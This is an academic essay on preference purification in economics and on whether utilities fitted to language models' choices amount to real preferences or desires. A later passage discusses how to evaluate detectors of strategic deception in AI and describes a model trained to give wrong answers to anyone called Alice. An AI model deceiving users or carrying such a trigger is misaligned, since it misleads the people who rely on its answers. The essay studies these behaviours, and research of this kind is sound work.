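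To test this assumption, Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, whose choices in a cafeteria depend on how prominently it displays the food. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and every piece of published information. It isn't obvious why the position of the cream cake on the counter wouldn't still affect SuperReasoner's choice, since seeing a cake up close can make someone want it without any error in his reasoning.

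Infante and colleagues conclude that preference purification assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychology explains how the shell distorts the agent's choices, but nobody explains how the agent came to have consistent preferences. In one experiment they discuss, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who owned one wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it. It is hard to see a good reason for such a large difference, but we can't tell from this which price is the mistake.

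The objection matters for decisions that people can't make for themselves. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal for a doctor who has to treat an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments. The doctor would use a psychological model to estimate how the patient misjudges probabilities and losses, correct for this, and choose the treatment that ranks highest under the corrected preferences. If the patient never had consistent preferences about these risks, the correction would create preferences instead of recovering them.

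Hausman questions the claims that purified preferences have no psychological basis and that there is little evidence for them. On his account, a preference is a person's judgement of how options compare once she has considered everything she thinks relevant. This account would explain why her preferences should not vary with things she considers irrelevant, but it would not explain why she must have formed a judgement about every pair of options.

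In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends preference purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns how their attitudes fit together. Beck argues that purification makes sense in terms of structural rationality, without assuming an inner rational agent. An interpreter could then assess the office worker's preferences for consistency without claiming that a perfect reasoner inside her already meets that standard.

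Thoma also thinks purified preferences are best understood as those a person ought to have, given her desires and commitments, rather than those she already has. But she points out that even if rationality requires someone to have precise and consistent preferences, it may not determine which ones. She uses the term *precision fallacy* for the mistake of assuming that if people ought to have precise preferences, we can already measure their welfare precisely.

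For example, by the numbers in the table, the office worker should prefer the ordinary apple to the chocolate if d, the weight she gives to health, is above 0.8, and the chocolate if it is below. If she orders the apple and then pays 20p to swap it for the chocolate, she has 20p less than if she had ordered the chocolate to begin with. That is a reason to settle on one side of 0.8, but not a reason to prefer either side, since she could also save the 20p by keeping the apple.

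Thoma argues that until she settles, there may be no fact about which snack is better for her by her own standards. Bernheim and Rangel avoid the fallacy because their method can leave the two snacks unranked. An economist could still rank the apple higher because it is healthier, but he would then be judging her welfare partly by his own standards.

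## Whether preferences ascribed to language models carry over

An interpreter who suspects that the layout of the order form affected the office worker's choice of snack can't send her back to the moment before she saw it. If he asks again, she may remember her first answer. Neither problem arises with a *language model*, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The program assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text, and the chatbot writes its reply by repeatedly picking a likely one. Each new conversation starts from the same point unless someone supplies text from earlier ones. Researchers can therefore ask the same question a thousand times, swap the options, reword the question or place it in the middle of another task. This lets them easily collect the branching histories that an interpreter of people mostly has to imagine.

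In these experiments, a model's "choice" is usually just the option label it outputs. Researchers disagree about whether a pattern of such choices amounts to a preference, and about which of the model's other behaviour the pattern should be consistent with.

### Fitting utilities to pairs of options

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked which outcome the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented every pair in both orders, and in most experiments they asked each question ten times.

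The answers varied between repetitions, so the researchers fitted a *random-utility model*, which treats an outcome's utility as a new random draw each time the question comes up. In their version, the utility of outcome x has a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the draws for different outcomes are independent. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

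where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose a kayak has a mean utility of 1 and a horse has 0. If both variances are 0.5, the model picks the kayak with probability Φ(1), or about 0.84. If both are 2, the probability falls to Φ(0.5), or about 0.69. A program searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

Like the exponential rule, this formula can't fit a cycle in which the model usually chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. It also has only 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each of 500 outcomes, to account for choices between 124,750 pairs. Researchers fit these parameters to some of the pairs and check whether they predict the choices between others. If they do, a single ranking summarises most of the choices the model makes when asked this way.

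A good fit doesn't show what produced the ranking. A program that always chose the description with the more cheerful words would fit very well. A good fit also doesn't show that the ranking affects anything except answers to this type of question. The usual accuracy score is also lenient because it measures only whether the fitted utilities identify the more likely answer, not whether they get its probability right.

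By this standard, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent. If a model answered by tossing a coin, any three outcomes would form a cycle with probability 1/4. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent. (A cycle of this kind is the counterpart, for pairs, of a violation of GARP.)

### Inconsistency within one format

A model's answer can depend on which option comes first, even if the wording stays the same. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option had that label. In either order, it chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They concluded that "always A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to pick one. They therefore averaged over the two orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, and the fitted utilities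 then predicted other choices better.

That reading is plausible, but a habit of picking "A" could also hide a small preference. Suppose that without the habit, the model would choose the kayak over the horse 62 per cent of the time (log odds of 0.5), and that the habit adds 2 to the log odds of whichever option comes first. The model then picks the kayak 92 per cent of the time when it comes first and 18 per cent when it comes second. The average is 55 per cent, which makes the preference look weaker than it is.

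Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead estimated the habit separately for each model and removed it from their measures of preference, but left it in when they counted cycles, arguing that intransitive choices are incoherent whatever causes them. Mazeika and colleagues would count a model that always answers "A" as indifferent and perfectly consistent.

This position bias affects the evidence that more capable models are more consistent. Across the 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested on Quora-style questions, the correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67. Excluding the six models with the strongest position bias changed it only to −0.60. But on a set of professional tasks, similar exclusions left a correlation of −0.25 among 13 models, which is compatible with no relationship. On those tasks, the apparent gain in consistency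 may come largely from weaker models' tendency to favour the option in one position.

### Disagreement between formats

A model can be perfectly consistent on one kind of question and still answer differently when the format changes. Mazeika and colleagues tested for this in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing them, relabelling the options and inserting the questions into long software-engineering logs. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated throughout. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models also named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

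Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and varied the order of the answer options (from "very important" down or from "not at all important" up) and whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the human populations of 15 countries.

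They also asked models to judge pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, for example one more individualist and one more collectivist. They compared separate ratings with direct comparisons, changed the number of points on the rating scale, assigned the model different roles, and sometimes asked for reasons before the rating. They tested each of these four changes on six cultural dimensions, and the change in format made a statistically significant difference in 14 of the 24 tests.

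The two studies conflict less than they appear to. When outcomes range from an asteroid impact to the gift of a kayak, a model can produce nearly the same overall ranking in two formats while reversing many close comparisons. And when Mazeika and colleagues varied the wording, they still made the model choose one of two options, whereas Khan and colleagues changed the kinds of answer it could give.

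That mattered for the most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering*. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form a ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. If a were 1 for two countries and b were 2.3 higher for the first, one life in the first would count as much as ten in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3. They calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

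Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the same 11 countries on two rating scales. It again favoured some countries on a four-point scale without a neutral answer, but it answered "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included one. They argue that the apparent values come from how the model is asked. They averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so their experiment bears more directly on the ranking of countries than on the ratio of ten to one.

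Neither format seems more correct than the other. If GPT-4o were simply indifferent, its forced choices should have split evenly after averaging over both orders. But one would also expect a chatbot that has learned to decline questions about whose life is worth more to answer "no preference". A better test would vary the number of lives at stake while keeping the neutral answer available. If the model breaks ties arbitrarily, it should still choose to save five lives rather than one, wherever the five people live.

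### Disagreement between words and actions

Researchers borrow the distinction between stated and revealed preferences from economics, but use "revealed" in different senses. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a shift from surveys towards observing what models choose in detailed scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that some of these scenarios are still hypothetical. A model that says it would divert a trolley is still just answering a question, and nothing happens as a result.

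In their own experiments, published in August 2026, the model named one of two tasks on the first line of its reply and then had to start doing it. One experiment offered shorter and longer versions of the same task. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as converting temperatures, than for creative work of the same length, such as writing metaphors. In another, models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect was about 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so models would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14 per cent of the time.

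The experiment closest to real work used GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Models tended to choose scientific and technical work over real estate. Their choices correlated less between models on these tasks than on the Quora questions, typically at 0.5 to 0.6 instead of 0.79. The researchers stopped each reply at 300 tokens (words or parts of words) to save money, but the model had no information about this limit when it chose.

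Wang and colleagues also told the models that they had free time. When the models could only write, a program labelled 336 of their 400 essays "contemplative". When they also had web search and other tools, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly produced mathematical pictures, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. An interpreter who had inferred from the essays that the models like quiet reflection would have poorly predicted what they did with the tools.

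Requiring a model to do the task it chooses gives the choice a consequence, but the model still chooses by naming an option in answer to a direct question. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (June 2026) looked for an effect of preferences that the model didn't have to state. They reported fitting utilities to seven models' choices among policies and among lives saved, by nationality, religion or species. These utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting.

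They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. The instructions described a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome sometimes had a high fitted utility for that model and sometimes a low one. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome each would fund. Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6).

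The models could have written better essays, since the ones they wrote with an added appeal to try hard won 76.8 per cent of the time. Larger differences in utility had no effect, and neither did letting the models reason before writing.

Given this result, it can't all be true that the fitted utilities measure what a model pursues, that the model believes the sponsor will pay, and that it works harder when more is at stake. The result doesn't show which assumption is false. A model that treats the competition as fiction has no reason to write better for the sake of the outcome, whatever it prefers. But when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, entries won 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no sponsor, so the models were responding to the text about consequences. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and a learned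 reaction to harmful text could explain the lower win rate without any weighing of outcomes.

Other results are mixed. Zhou and Ackerman report that Katarina Slama and colleagues, also in 2026, found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals, but had little or no consistent effect on how well they did tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026) compares models' answers to standard preference questions with their play in strategic games. The preferences in the answers did not consistently account for the play. However, when the researchers jointly estimated preferences and departures from optimal play from one game, the estimates helped to predict behaviour in other games.

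The table lists the models behind the main results, since a finding about GPT-4o may not hold for its successors.

| Study | Date | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | February 2025 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, and open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families |
| Khan and colleagues | March 2025 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large |
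| Zhou and Ackerman | June 2026 | DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B, Qwen3.6 Plus |
| Wang and colleagues | August 2026 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, o3, gpt-oss-120b, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large, Grok 4.1, Qwen3.5 27B, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 |

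### Whether these dispositions amount to desires

Philosophers often define desire by what an agent is disposed to do. On Robert Stalnaker's account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply such accounts to *language agents*, programs that store observations, goals and plans as text and use a language model to decide what to do next. In one simulated town, an agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. These conversations would have little connection to each other without the goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents have beliefs and desires on any viable theory based only on behavioural dispositions or on how well an interpreter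 can make sense of them.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious about language models in general. They think the evidence that the models represent the world is quite strong. For example, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then trained a second program to read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. The second program got only 1.7 per cent of squares wrong. But representing a board does not amount to wanting to win, so to assess desires, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find its behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive, and leave the question open.

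The experiments on utilities seem to support that caution. A ranking that predicts 94 per cent of answers is stable. But if it has no effect on how well the model writes when the preferred outcome depends on the quality of the writing, it looks more like a disposition to give certain answers than to bring those outcomes about.

Testing a method for detecting strategic deception requires examples in which a model is definitely trying to cause a false belief for some purpose. To label such examples, researchers have to know what the model believes and what it is aiming at. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that determining this is difficult at best, and that for current models there may be no single right answer.

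One obstacle is that a trained reaction can look like a plan. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may intend to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets it into the garden. An observer could check whether the dog changes its approach when the owner is obviously sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably has no aim for what Alice believes. Researchers can test for such an aim by changing the prompt so that the model should expect her to believe something different, then checking whether its answers change.

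Prompts create further difficulties. If researchers tell a model to act as a dishonest trader, its lies may show an intention to deceive or only a willingness to play the part. A prompt can also change what the model appears to believe, so a model that contradicts its earlier answer may be honest both times. Under Lewis's principle of fit, beliefs change by conditionalising on new evidence. But in a text-only conversation, evidence, instructions and fiction all arrive as text, so the interpreter has to decide which of these each sentence is before he can say how the model's beliefs should change.

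The same doubt applies to the party planner, which may only be playing a character who wants a party. Someone who thinks desires are just the best interpretation of behaviour could reply that if the planner plays this character in every circumstance, there is nothing further to find out about whether it wants a party. That reply is much less convincing if the planner stops playing the character when its instructions change.

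### Model, persona or conversation

Which answers have to agree depends on what the interpreter is ascribing preferences to. If it is the *model*, meaning the trained program, then all its conversations form one record, whatever instructions it was given. That record can be very inconsistent. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each. The utilities for Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez but only 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. Pooling the Sanders and Trump answers would be like treating two people's purchases as one person's.

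If the interpreter is studying a *persona*, the character that a model's training or instructions lead it to present, the two politicians' answers needn't agree with each other, but answers given under the same persona must still agree across repetitions, formats and tasks. Studying the persona seems the most natural choice for a chatbot with a settled character, and Goldstein and Levinstein think that questions about dispositions to act mainly concern the chatbot rather than the underlying model.

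But the interpreter then needs a rule for when a persona has changed. Khan and colleagues asked models to judge application letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and treated differences in their answers as instability. Someone who regards these as separate personas could accept the differences, as they would if three people had answered. But if any rewording could introduce a new persona, this reasoning could remove every conflict. The instructions don't settle whether the persona has changed, since a model may fail to become the character they describe. When Khan and colleagues asked models to answer surveys as people from particular countries, the models' answers differed more from those of real people than the answers of different nationalities differed from one another.

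Finally, the interpreter could treat each *conversation* as a separate agent. Only answers within the same conversation would then have to agree. The answers to the $3,000 question would not be evidence of a position habit, because a different agent answered each version. Most of the evidence for coherent utilities would also lose its force, since it comes from questions that researchers asked independently. Yet those independent answers fit a single ranking quite well, which would be very unlikely if the conversations had nothing in common. The interpreter could explain the fit by their shared model, much as Lewis used the typical role of a state in a population to interpret Karl, but he would then be using one conversation as evidence about another.

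The boundaries are different for a language agent. Its stored memories and goals connect many conversations, while another agent running on the same model may have opposite goals. The party planner's invitation on one day should be consistent with its plans for the next, but its neighbours don't have to want a party. So to predict a working agent, an observer should test the model together with the instructions, memory and tools it will have. An observer who tests the model alone has to assume that adding them wouldn't change its answers.
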